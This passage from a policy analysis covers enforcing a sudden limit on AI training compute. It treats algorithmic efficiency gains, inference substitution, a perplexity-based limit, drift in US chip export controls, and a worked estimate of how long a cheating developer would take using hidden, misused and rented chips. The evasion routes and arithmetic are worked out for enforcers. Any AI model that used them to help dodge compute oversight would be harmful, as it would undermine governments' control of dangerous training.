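The table applies this to the midnight order's limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. Today, 3,250 H100s can reach that limit in 90 days. The last column shows how many H100s could train an equally capable model in the same time two years later.

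| Efficiency gain per year | Equivalent of the limit after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | H100s needed after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 1,440 |
| 3-fold | 3 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 360 |
| 10-fold | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ | 33 |

With a 3-fold gain, within two years the order would allow nearly everything that a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP allows now. With a 10-fold gain, a model that today requires a site drawing over 3 megawatts would need only a few servers, too few for satellites to find.

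The 3-fold figure comes from several sources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a gain of roughly 2 to 6 times a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of 3 to 4 times. The 10-fold figure comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026. Its writer, Anson Ho, gives 10 as his best guess and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He warns that his guess might be different on another day.

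*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is at the top of the range and implies that the compute needed for a given capability halves every two months. At that rate, after one year developers could comply with the midnight order and still reach capabilities that take 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP today.

### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

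Some of the disagreement arises because the estimates count different things. Several of the lower ones cover only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out most of the gains from post-training, the later stages that teach it to reason and follow instructions. MIRI instead looked for the models that reached each score on a group of benchmarks with the least training compute. It fitted a line for each score and averaged the slopes, with weights it describes as subjective.

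That method also gives a developer credit for help from other people's models. In distillation, a small model learns from the answers of a larger one, called the teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities using about 3 percent of the training compute. This saves compute for whoever trains the small model, but someone has to train the teacher first.

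The data are also thin. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and a benchmark becomes useless once every new model scores near the top. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models directly and estimates gains of 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, but describes the method as quite unreliable. Developers can also tune a model to do well on known tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

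The gain may also depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that methods improved efficiency perhaps 20-fold over ten years for very small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP. An earlier study had put the gain at 22,000-fold for the field as a whole. At 2023 levels of compute, most of the measured improvement came from the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute, so developers who used ever more compute appeared to be inventing better methods faster than they were. Epoch AI notes that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and that the paper extrapolates from them to runs 100,000 times larger.

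If this explanation is right, a limit that stops runs from growing also slows the gains in efficiency. The 1.5-fold figure in the table has not been measured. Rahman assumed it for a world with a strict international agreement that also restricts research, after corresponding with the agreement's designers. Better training data could make the limit erode faster. Ho thinks data accounts for much of the progress, and a developer can improve its data without a larger cluster.

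The rate of progress an enforcer should assume depends on the threat it is trying to prevent. A hidden developer trying to reproduce an existing dangerous model can learn from published methods and perhaps from the model's own answers, so the higher estimates are safer to use. A developer trying to surpass every existing model has no stronger model to learn from and will probably progress more slowly.

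To keep the limit equally effective, the government would have to divide its threshold by *g* every year. With a 10-fold annual gain, the threshold would fall from 10²⁵ to 10²³ FLOP in two years, a total that 16 H100s can reach in about six months. By then the order would apply to university laboratories. Barnett concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would also need some restrictions on research. Those are harder to enforce than a limit on chips, especially if AI systems can do the research.

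### More thinking in place of more training

A developer can also train a smaller model and have it use more compute on each question, either by writing out a long chain of reasoning or by making many attempts and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act and the revoked US reporting order set thresholds for training compute but attached no duties to inference. It suggests that extra inference could let a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP match one trained with 10²⁶.

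The best available measurements suggest that Ansari's hundredfold saving would be difficult. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared benchmark scores for models trained with different amounts of compute and estimated that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times as much inference. In his clearest example, a test of graduate-level science questions, models trained with around 10²⁴ FLOP used 1.6 million tokens to score 70 percent, while those trained with around 10²⁵ used 111,000. That is a 14-fold difference, so the factor of 25 may be somewhat high. By his ratio, a hundredfold saving would take more than 600 times as much inference.

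Extra inference might not make up for less training compute, however much is used. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores stop improving after a certain number of tokens, and models trained with more compute do better at every level of inference. In a comparison of two OpenAI models released on the same day, the larger one gained about five times as much from each extra token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on a test of handling customers' requests. Extra inference was generally a better substitute on easier tasks, which is reassuring for a government worried about the hardest ones. But newer models can use more tokens before their scores level off, so extra inference is becoming a better substitute.

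The total compute also depends on how often people use the model. Suppose the smaller model has 100 billion parameters and needs an extra 1.5 million tokens for each hard question. At two operations per parameter per token, that is 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per question, so saving 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on training would free enough compute for about 30 million such questions. A company with many millions of users would soon use more compute than it had saved, while a group with a few thousand valuable problems, such as finding flaws in software, would keep nearly all of the savings.

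Cloud companies could report customers who use unusually large amounts of inference, much as they could report large training jobs. Ansari examined 20 ways of governing inference and found that the underlying technology for 15 is already in commercial use. None would be adequate against a state that ran the model itself. Cloud companies also can't monitor people who run a published model on their own machines.

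Developers can also use inference to improve training. They can let a model work on a problem for a long time, then use its best answers to train a new model of the same size that reaches such answers faster. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for this exist, since the cost of running one group of benchmark tests at a given level of performance is falling about 73-fold a year, but he cannot observe whether companies are doing it. A rule could cover this route by counting the compute used to generate training examples toward the training run's total, as the European Commission's guidance already does for private synthetic data.

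### Does substitution defeat a limit?

Critics of compute limits can point to all of this. Hooker, a critic Ansari discusses, calls the thresholds shortsighted because they assume a stable relationship between training compute and capability. The American experience adds a practical objection, because companies redesigned their chips in weeks and BIS took a year to respond.

The usual reply is that switching to substitutes costs money, takes time and gives worse results. Buyers' behaviour supports this, since few would pay the high prices that smuggled Nvidia chips fetch in China if Huawei's chips or a rented cluster served them equally well.

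Higher costs buy only a certain amount of time, however. If a substitute costs *c* times as much as the route the government has closed, efficiency gains cancel the extra cost after:

**t = log c ÷ log g years**

If a substitute costs three times as much, efficiency gains of 3-fold a year offset the extra cost in one year. At 10-fold a year this takes about six months, and at 1.5-fold nearly three years.

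How much this matters depends on the purpose of the limit. If the United States wants to keep China's developers behind its own, the gains do not cancel the advantage, because American developers benefit from them too. A rival who pays three times as much for compute still gets a third as much for the same budget. If a government wants to stop anyone from building a model above some level of capability, the gains weaken the limit every month. A fixed limit on compute can postpone such a model, and the government has to use the delay to put other measures in place.

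Renting compute abroad weakens a limit more than the other substitutes do, because it costs the user almost nothing extra. A government should therefore deal with foreign rental before domestic chips or small sites.

### Limiting what the model can do

One way to avoid erosion is to limit the performance of the model instead of the compute used to make it. Jakub Pachocki's proposal of November 2026 would do this with perplexity, the measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers usually report its logarithm:

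**log-perplexity = −(average of log p)**

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score zero, so lower is better.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began producing what he calls groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. If the company uses natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37 percent, and a model scoring 0.76 gave it 47 percent. Pachocki expects more major capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but he does not know what they will be.

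Before going past the first limit, developers would have to meet a stated condition, such as finding a better way to monitor how models reason. According to do Rosario, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea.

A perplexity limit would solve the erosion problem for pretraining. If a new method cut the necessary compute tenfold, developers would reach the limit sooner but could not lawfully pass it. The chips used and the country where training took place would not affect a model's perplexity. Developers track perplexity throughout training, so a company could stop a run as it approached the limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone.

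Pachocki acknowledges the proposal's main gap, which is that the limit would not cover post-training or extra inference, because teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that developers could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers by post-training alone.

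The scores are also hard to compare, because companies test their models on different text. OpenAI's figures come from tests on its own computer code, which other developers do not have. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily build a shared test. A harder problem is that nobody knows the lowest score any model could achieve. Near that floor, a tiny improvement could represent a large gain in ability, so a limit that looked cautious might still allow much more capable models.

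Companies could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that can never produce the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would appear very weak. Auditors would catch this trick, but a company could hide a subtler one in its choice of training data or in how it divides text into tokens. Auditors would therefore have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to check for hidden abilities.

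Finally, companies would keep looking for better methods even while they could not fully use them. If efficiency improved tenfold in a year, anyone who broke the limit or stole the methods could immediately jump ahead. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal despite these problems, but would support it much more strongly if it also restricted research into more efficient pretraining.

Neither a fixed compute limit nor a perplexity test is enough for the midnight order. A fixed limit becomes less effective over time, and a developer with a hidden cluster would not submit its model for testing. Officials could use a low compute threshold to decide which runs need an auditor, and a shared set of tests, including perplexity, to decide which of those runs may continue. They could then lower the threshold as methods improve without banning more research, because crossing it would only trigger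 an inspection.

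## How enforcement weakens after the first months

Lowering a threshold every year and auditing companies' foreign compute rentals require officials who are still willing and able to do this work long after the limit takes effect. Enforcement drift, the gradual change in what a rule means in practice, can happen in four ways, each with its own early sign.

| Kind of drift | What changes | Early sign |
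|---|---|---|
| Non-enforcement | Officials leave the text alone but stop applying it | The date for compliance approaches and officials have issued no forms or guidance |
| Wider licensing | Officials permit more of what the rule restricts | A softer standard of review, followed by larger applications |
| Lack of staff | Officials want to apply the rule but cannot keep up | A longer wait between a tip and a visit |
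| Political bargain | Leaders suspend or trade away part of the rule | A politician announces an exception before the agency has written its terms |

US controls on AI chip exports have shown all four since January 2025.

### A rule that BIS never enforced

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, days before President Biden left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the agency announced that it would repeal the rule, and its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told officials not to enforce it in the meantime. The agency argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It promised a formal repeal and a replacement but gave no date for either.

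Both came eighteen months later, on 19 November 2026, in the document that set the new controls on remote access. In that document, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirms that it never enforced the old rule.

Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* compares the May decision to throwing out a working toaster before buying a new one. In October 2023, BIS described the rental of computing power to Chinese AI developers as a concern. It closed this gap on paper in January 2025 with the Diffusion Rule, which would have restricted some of these rentals. It reopened the gap in May and closed it again in November 2026. Late in that period, Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres.

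BIS did leave a warning in place. According to Mondaq, it told suppliers in May 2025 that a data centre training models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible military or intelligence use. A red flag obliges a supplier to look more closely, but it is much weaker than a licence requirement because the supplier decides whether what it finds is good enough.

BIS announced what it was doing, but an agency could stop opening cases without saying so. Careful companies would then keep paying to comply while their less careful competitors did not, and outsiders could detect the change only from the number of inspections and penalties.

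### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, because buyers might use the chip in a supercomputer. Officials said the requirement would last "for the indefinite future", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). AMD's MI308 came under the same restriction. Three months later, according to Wccftech's *House CCP Committee's Chair*, Nvidia announced that it would apply to resume sales and that officials had assured it of prompt approval. Licences were still required, but officials were now willing to grant them.

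In August the administration agreed to let the two companies sell in China in return for a share of the revenue. A White House spokesman told Semafor (*Republican China hawk dings Trump on chips*, 2025) that the government could raise money and protect national security at the same time. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on China, objected that the arrangement gave the government a reason to approve sales.

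President Trump went further in December 2025 and cleared the more powerful H200 for sale to China, with a 25 percent fee for the government, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). BIS published the matching change in its licensing policy, including the conditions for sales, on 15 January 2026, about five weeks after the president's announcement. Besides the volume cap and customer screening, the conditions required independent laboratories in the United States to test the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

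### Many licences, few deliveries

Licence applications are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published a set of them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X.

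Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power into China by the end of 2025. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so six months of licences covered more computing power than that.

Few of the licensed chips seem to have arrived. Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters that Kessler told the committee on 14 July of "minimal exports" of H200s. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) reports that the published records list several of the largest approved orders as not shipped. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

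Approvals show how much officials were willing to allow, while shipments show how much computing power China gained. Approvals alone overstate the effect so far because some licences are unused. But they give a warning that shipment figures don't, since a company with an unused licence may still place the order later.

The approval rate is less useful than either, because companies that expect a partial refusal have an incentive to request more chips than they need. BIS approved about a quarter of the chips requested, but that share may make it look stricter than it was.

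The choice of buyers caused as much anger as the total. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD together received approval for 272,000 chips, or 31 percent of the total. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes support China's military. Outlook India reports that Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, called this "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the security risk. The department replied that it was following the January rule, which added security requirements.

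### Why the administration allows sales

The administration's main argument for the sales is that the chips are generations behind the best American ones, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). When the administration reopened H20 sales, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials also said Chinese companies could already get chips as good or better, according to Shorouk News' *لجنة في الكونجرس تنتقد السماح ببيع رقائق إنفيديا للصين*. Supporters of the sales also hope Chinese developers will keep depending on American suppliers instead of helping Huawei improve.

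Critics in both parties oppose selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House hearing in January 2026 that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Senior Democratic senators called the H200 far more capable than anything China could make. They pointed out that DeepSeek had just named its lack of advanced American chips as its biggest obstacle, according to IANS's *Trump’s chip export move to China sparks bipartisan outcry* (2025).

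Moolenaar disputed the argument about Huawei in a letter described in Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. He wrote that Huawei's recent gains came from a chip it had obtained illegally through shell companies, and he expected its next chip, made entirely in Chinese factories, to be worse. He thought the existing controls were working and the government was about to give up their benefit.

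Much of the disagreement comes from comparing individual chips instead of total computing power. A Huawei chip may well match an H20, and the H200 is an older product. But Kessler's own upper estimate of Huawei's 2025 production was equivalent to about 120,000 H100s, and the approved licences covered more than seven times that much computing power. Unless Huawei's output has grown enormously since, the critics are right that sales on this scale would add a lot to China's total. The dependence argument is harder to dismiss, because developers who write their software for Nvidia's chips are slower to switch. Their dependence gives the United States influence over future purchases, though not over chips already exported.

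### Too few people to check

BIS had 11 export control officers stationed abroad, according to a figure cited at a February 2026 hearing. They check all kinds of controlled goods, not just chips. If each visit takes a week, including travel and a written report, they can make about 500 visits a year. Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of data centres drawing more than 1 megawatt at between 1,325 and 30,000. Some are in the United States, where other staff can visit them, but visiting even 1,325 would take the overseas officers more than two years.

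Kessler called the agency's enforcement unit overburdened at the hearing in July, according to the website Legis1. He was defending a request to raise the agency's budget by $215 million for the 2027 financial year. Members of both parties complained about gaps in enforcement and a stalled Entity List, the blacklist BIS added Megaspeed to in November. The BIS STRENGTH Act, a separate proposal in Congress, is meant to give the agency more people to review applications.

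Large penalties can make up for some of this, since a smuggler cares about the likely loss. The Export Control Reform Act allows civil penalties of up to twice the value of the transaction. With that fine in place of the fourfold one assumed earlier, and leaving out prison and the loss of the goods, smuggling breaks even when:

**p = m ÷ (m + 2)**

Officials would have to catch and fine 20 percent of smugglers at a profit margin of 50 percent, and about 33 percent at a margin of 100 percent. With a fourfold fine, those shares would fall to 11 and 20 percent. A lower fine therefore requires more inspectors.

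The November rule is stricter, but it also gives the same agency more work. The agency's staff must now judge licence applications from foreign data centres, read monthly shipment reports from exporters and check claims that chips are used only for recommender systems. If the agency does not add staff, they are less likely to read each report carefully.

### Controls can also harden

Controls can also tighten over time. The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced its controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022 and announced tighter ones on 17 October 2023 in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). Officials had learned from Nvidia's redesigned chips where the first version was weak. In November 2026 the bureau tightened the rules again, this time for rented computing and for countries with a high risk of diversion.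 It also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the US export-control system.

The same rule repealed the remaining provisions of the Diffusion Rule, including a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and a control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight. The January policy on H200 sales stayed in force. By late November the United States had therefore made it harder than a year earlier for a Chinese company to rent advanced chips in Malaysia, but easier for it to get permission to buy H200s for use at home. Different offices were moving the controls in different directions, so calling enforcement simply "weaker" or "stronger" would be misleading.

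BIS's announcement credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the November rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue it. BIS staff still have to apply it. A rule that comes from outside the agency may get less attention once its supporters move on, though it is too early to know whether that will happen here.

Officials seem to tighten controls only after they see a specific failure, such as the A800 or the rentals in Southeast Asia, while a steady stream of reasonable requests seems to be enough to get them to loosen controls. This hypothesis is drawn from one country's experience, but it would explain why BIS's two rounds of tightening came one year and four years after the original controls, while the H20 restriction softened within three months.

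### Why a sudden limit is especially exposed

A government that imposes a rule overnight hears most of the objections after the rule begins, whereas a year of consultation would have raised them beforehand. It also has few supporters outside the offices that wrote the rule. BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule while the public could still comment on it, and India's central bank issued more than one circular a day in the first weeks of the country's banknote ban. Many such changes are sensible corrections, but a hurried correction can look the same as a hurried concession to a powerful company.

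Harm from the limit also appears before any benefit. A chip company can calculate its lost sales within a quarter, and a hospital can describe the service it had to switch off. If the limit stops someone from training a dangerous model, officials who defend it six months later have to weigh that known harm against a disaster nobody can prove would have happened.

Enforcement weakens further each month as dependence on AI services grows. A company that has replaced part of its customer service with a chatbot cannot easily hire the staff back, so it will push harder for an exemption than it would have a year earlier. The order could leave existing services running, but their operators will want more chips as demand grows, and those chips can also train models.

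Small concessions add up quickly. Suppose that the midnight order covers a million H100s, and that each month officials free 3 percent of the chips still restricted. No single decision looks important. After *t* months, the share that is free is:

**1 − 0.97ᵗ**

If exemptions release 3 percent of the remaining restricted chips each month, 31 percent will be free after one year and 52 percent after two. The first month frees 30,000 chips, which could train nine models past the order's limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days if their holders used them for that. Officials who judge each application on its merits might never notice the total, because each one could be justified.

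If a sudden limit follows an alarming incident, the public may support it strongly at first. This gives it one advantage over a slow limit, because the government can use those weeks to pass safeguards for the limit that it could not pass later.

### Fixed review dates

The simplest protection is to require officials to review the limit every six months and publish their reasons for any change. In May 2025 BIS had no deadline for the replacement it promised, and companies waited eighteen months. A deadline would at least have made the delay visible.

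Whether a limit lapses or continues when officials miss a review deadline matters more than the date of the deadline. If it lapses, opponents can end it just by delaying renewal, but if it continues, an emergency order could last for decades without a vote. A reasonable compromise is to keep the limit in force through each six-month review but require the legislature to vote after two years. The reviews would also be a good time to lower a FLOP threshold as training methods improve.

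### Limits written into statute

An agency can loosen its own policy with a notice in the Federal Register, as BIS did with the H200. Congress has considered limiting that freedom. Mast's AI Overwatch Act would require officials to tell Congress about planned sales of AI chips to China and other rival countries, and would let Congress block the sales, Axios reports. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, despite opposition from within the White House, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). In June Mast was still trying to put chip controls into law, with an amendment to the Export Control Reform Act that the House Rules Committee (2026) published.

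American committees rarely agree on a disputed policy by more than 42 to 2, so the slow progress after that vote is strong evidence that this remedy is hard to obtain. A threshold fixed by statute would also be out of date within a year or two if training efficiency improves 3-fold or 10-fold annually, and Congress might not return to it. The better design is for the statute to set the ceiling on licences and the duty to notify, and to let the agency lower the technical threshold on its own, so that only loosening the limits would need a vote.

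A statute would make a political bargain harder to strike, but it would not add inspectors, and it would still depend on someone to enforce it.

### Published compliance figures

US law already requires BIS to report yearly to two congressional committees on certain export licences and on checks of how buyers use the goods. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* points out that lawmakers could request this information before, but BIS must now provide it unasked. The bill's text in the Congressional Record (2025) keeps details of individual applications confidential, but not totals.

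The H200 licences show how slowly information reaches the public when totals are not published promptly. On 22 December 2025, Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded information on the planned sales (Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*, 2025). The public saw the detailed records eleven months later, when the newest approvals in them were about six months old. A forbidden training run on 3,250 H100s takes 90 days, so yearly figures are far too slow for the midnight order. Monthly figures would be enough if they covered chips approved and delivered, total computing power licensed, sites visited and violations found.

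Publishing the standard of review would help outsiders interpret the totals. A separate U.S. House bill, *H.R. 8284*, would give the Commerce Department 90 days to publish the factors officials should weigh when they start from a presumption of refusal. Companies could use those factors to write more persuasive applications, but also to tell when officials had treated a competitor more generously.

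Inspection counts can mislead if officials know they will be judged by the total. Ten visits to small, cooperative sites look better in a table than one difficult visit to a large site, so officials are tempted to choose the easy sites. Reporting the share of registered computing power that inspectors have checked would remove most of that temptation.

### Outside monitors

Someone outside the agency should be able to check its figures. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has reviewed how the Commerce Department developed and applied its chip controls. GAO published that review, *Export Controls* (December 2024), more than two years after the first of those controls. Such a review is useful for improving a permanent system but would come much too late for a sudden limit.

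A monitor for the midnight order would need access to individual licences from the first week and permission to publish without the agency's consent. Each month it could choose 50 approvals at random and check whether the chips were at the licensed location and used for the licensed work. Companies would object, with some reason, to more people seeing their secrets, so the monitor's staff should face the same limits on later employment as inspectors. A monitor cannot force an unwilling government to act. Mast's disclosure put pressure on the administration because he had the legal power to publish and a committee that wanted answers. A monitor without similar power and support might be easy to ignore.

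### Money that nobody has to ask for

An agency that depends on yearly budgets can lose its inspectors even if the rule stays the same. Dedicated funding would protect it. If every one of the 879,000 approved chips had sold for $30,000, the 25 percent fee would have raised about $6.6 billion, some 30 times the budget increase that Kessler was seeking. But an agency funded from such fees would gain from each licence it granted, which is a stronger form of Moolenaar's objection.

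A flat charge on registered chips would fund the agency without making its income depend on whether it approves or refuses applications. In a country with five million AI chips, an annual charge of $50 per chip, less than 0.2 percent of the assumed purchase price, would raise $250 million a year. The agency would also collect more money if it found unregistered chips. Because the charge would give owners a small reason to hide their chips, the government should collect it from sellers and large data centres where it can, and waive it in the first months, when it most needs owners to register.

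## Judging whether the limit holds: a worked example

The figures an agency publishes about licences and inspections describe its own work. To judge the limit itself, officials have to estimate how much longer the forbidden activity takes because of it:

**delay = time the forbidden run takes under the limit − time it would have taken without it**

They then have to weigh that delay against the limit's harm to people whose work is permitted. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) considers two drawbacks of a check, the money spent on running it and the burden on private companies, and judges both by discussion, without a formal model. A sudden limit adds a third drawback by preventing lawful computing.

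The delay refers to a training run of a stated size, which is only a stand-in for a dangerous model.

### Why the usual figures can all rise while a limit fails

Suppose smugglers try to move 4,000 chips in one year and customs officers seize 1,000. The next year smugglers try to move 20,000 and officers seize 2,000. Seizures have doubled, but the number of chips that got through has risen from 3,000 to 18,000. Officials see only the seizures. Epoch AI has estimated the share of smuggling that investigators detect, but its range is so wide that it does little to help officials work out how many chips got through.

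Tighter rules can also increase smuggling. Between April and July 2025, after the H20 restriction began, smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China, according to a Financial Times report that Epoch AI cites. Detection can also lag, because investigators who catch a repeat offender often uncover his earlier shipments too. A jump in detected smuggling may therefore reflect shipments made two years earlier.

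Declared totals can rise simply because there are more chips. Epoch AI finds that new AI computing capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months. If a country's declared chips increase from 900,000 to 1.2 million while its total stock grows from 1 million to 1.5 million, its undeclared stock triples to 300,000. Declared totals also show little about how people use the chips, so an inspector needs evidence about individual computing jobs. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that even a model's total training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, is too coarse to show whether a developer is following detailed rules.

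A licence refusal stops one sale, but the applicant may still rent chips abroad. If many do, refusals and foreign rentals will rise together. A fall in sales is also hard to interpret. After the United States eased its H20 restriction, China restricted imports of the chip, so low sales afterwards were poor evidence of strict American enforcement.

Officials should therefore also use figures that their own agency does not produce, such as the gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs records or the stock that dealers advertise online. In the listings that CNAS found, server sellers claimed an average of about 1,200 restricted chips each. Dealers may exaggerate, but changes in their claims or prices do not depend on how many inspections an agency chooses to make.

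### An invented developer with a million chips

In this invented case, a developer has 1,000,000 H100-equivalents when a limit takes effect. That is a large but realistic number, as Epoch AI estimates that the American developer xAI had roughly 660,000 at the end of 2025. The developer wants to complete a forbidden training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 50 times the limit in the midnight order. Its chips fall into three groups, and it also rents some abroad.

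| Group | Chips | Share available for the forbidden run | Usable chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 10,000 | All | 10,000 |
| Exempt | 100,000 | 5 percent, misused | 5,000 |
| Declared | 890,000 | 5 percent, not accounted for | 44,500 |
| Rented abroad | 5,000 | All | 5,000 |
| Total | 1,005,000 | | 64,500 |

Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40 percent of that. The usable chips are scattered among many sites and jobs, so the example multiplies their output by a further 0.4 for the time they lose in working together. The run then takes:

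**5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (64,500 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 0.4) ≈ 48 million seconds, or about 560 days**

Without the limit, the developer could use its million chips openly, avoid the scattering penalty, and finish in about 14.5 days. The limit therefore delays the run by about 545 days, or a year and a half.

The 560 days are the shortest time that officials cannot rule out, given what they know, rather than a forecast of when the developer will finish. Inspectors cannot explain 5 percent of the declared work, but all of that work would be lawful if the developer were honest. The calculation assumes that a cheating developer could combine every usable chip in a single run, which would be hard to organise and harder to keep secret.

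The delay depends heavily on the size of the run. At the same speed, the developer would pass the midnight order's limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in 11 days. Scher and colleagues would also ban more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on existing models. In theory, the 64,500 chips could do that much in under three hours. A limit can therefore considerably delay the next generation of very large models while barely slowing improvements to existing ones.

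### Changing one input at a time

The table below changes one assumption in each row and leaves the others as they were. Times are rounded to the nearest ten days.

| Change | Usable chips | Days to finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64,500 | 560 |
| 1 percent of declared work unaccounted for | 28,900 | 1,250 |
| 10 percent of declared work unaccounted for | 109,000 | 330 |
| No hidden chips | 54,500 | 660 |
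| 50,000 hidden chips | 104,500 | 350 |
| 25 percent of exempt chips misused | 84,500 | 430 |
| 50,000 chips rented abroad | 109,500 | 330 |
| Scattering factor of 0.8 | 64,500 | 280 |
| Training efficiency improves 3-fold a year | 64,500 | 330 |
| Training efficiency improves 10-fold a year | 64,500 | 240 |

The efficiency rows assume that methods improve continuously and that the developer adopts each improvement in the middle of the run. An operation performed after *t* years then does the work of 3ᵗ operations today. The 560-day run contains 1.54 years of work at today's efficiency, so the developer finishes when:

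**(3ᵗ − 1) ÷ ln 3 = 1.54, which gives t ≈ 0.9 years, or about 330 days**

If the developer had to choose its methods at the start of the training run and keep them, it would finish soonest by waiting about 170 days for better ones and then training for another 330, for a total of about 500 days. Real developers can change some methods during a run but not all, so the actual time probably falls between the two figures, and an enforcer should plan for the shorter one.

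The example also assumes that the developer gets no new chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, Google's AI chips, according to Epoch AI. If the developer secretly obtained 5,000 H100-equivalents each quarter, 0.25 percent of that amount, it would finish in about 470 days instead of 560.

### Declared chips leak more than hidden ones

In this example, declared chips supply 44,500 of the usable 64,500, more than four times as many as hidden chips do. Finding every hidden chip would add about 100 days to the run, while reducing the unexplained share of declared work from 5 percent to 1 percent would add nearly 700. The government should therefore spend its next million dollars on better checks at known sites, unless those checks cost far more than searching.

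That seems to contradict Koopmanschap and Barten, who conclude that the search for hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail. The difference comes mainly from the size of the forbidden run. Ten thousand hidden chips at a single site, without the scattering penalty, would need about four years to perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the developer would have to use declared chips as well. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the hidden site would need only 29 days and the developer would not need its declared chips. Hidden chips therefore become the greater danger as a limit gets stricter or training methods improve.

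The order also reverses if inspectors can account for nearly all declared work. Once the unexplained share falls below about 1.1 percent, the 890,000 declared chips supply fewer than 10,000 usable ones. The order reverses too if the hidden stock is larger than officials think. If the same scattering penalty applies to everyone, that takes more than 44,500 hidden chips. If the hidden chips are all at one efficient site, about 18,000 would do as much work as the leak from declared chips.

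### Is the delay long enough?

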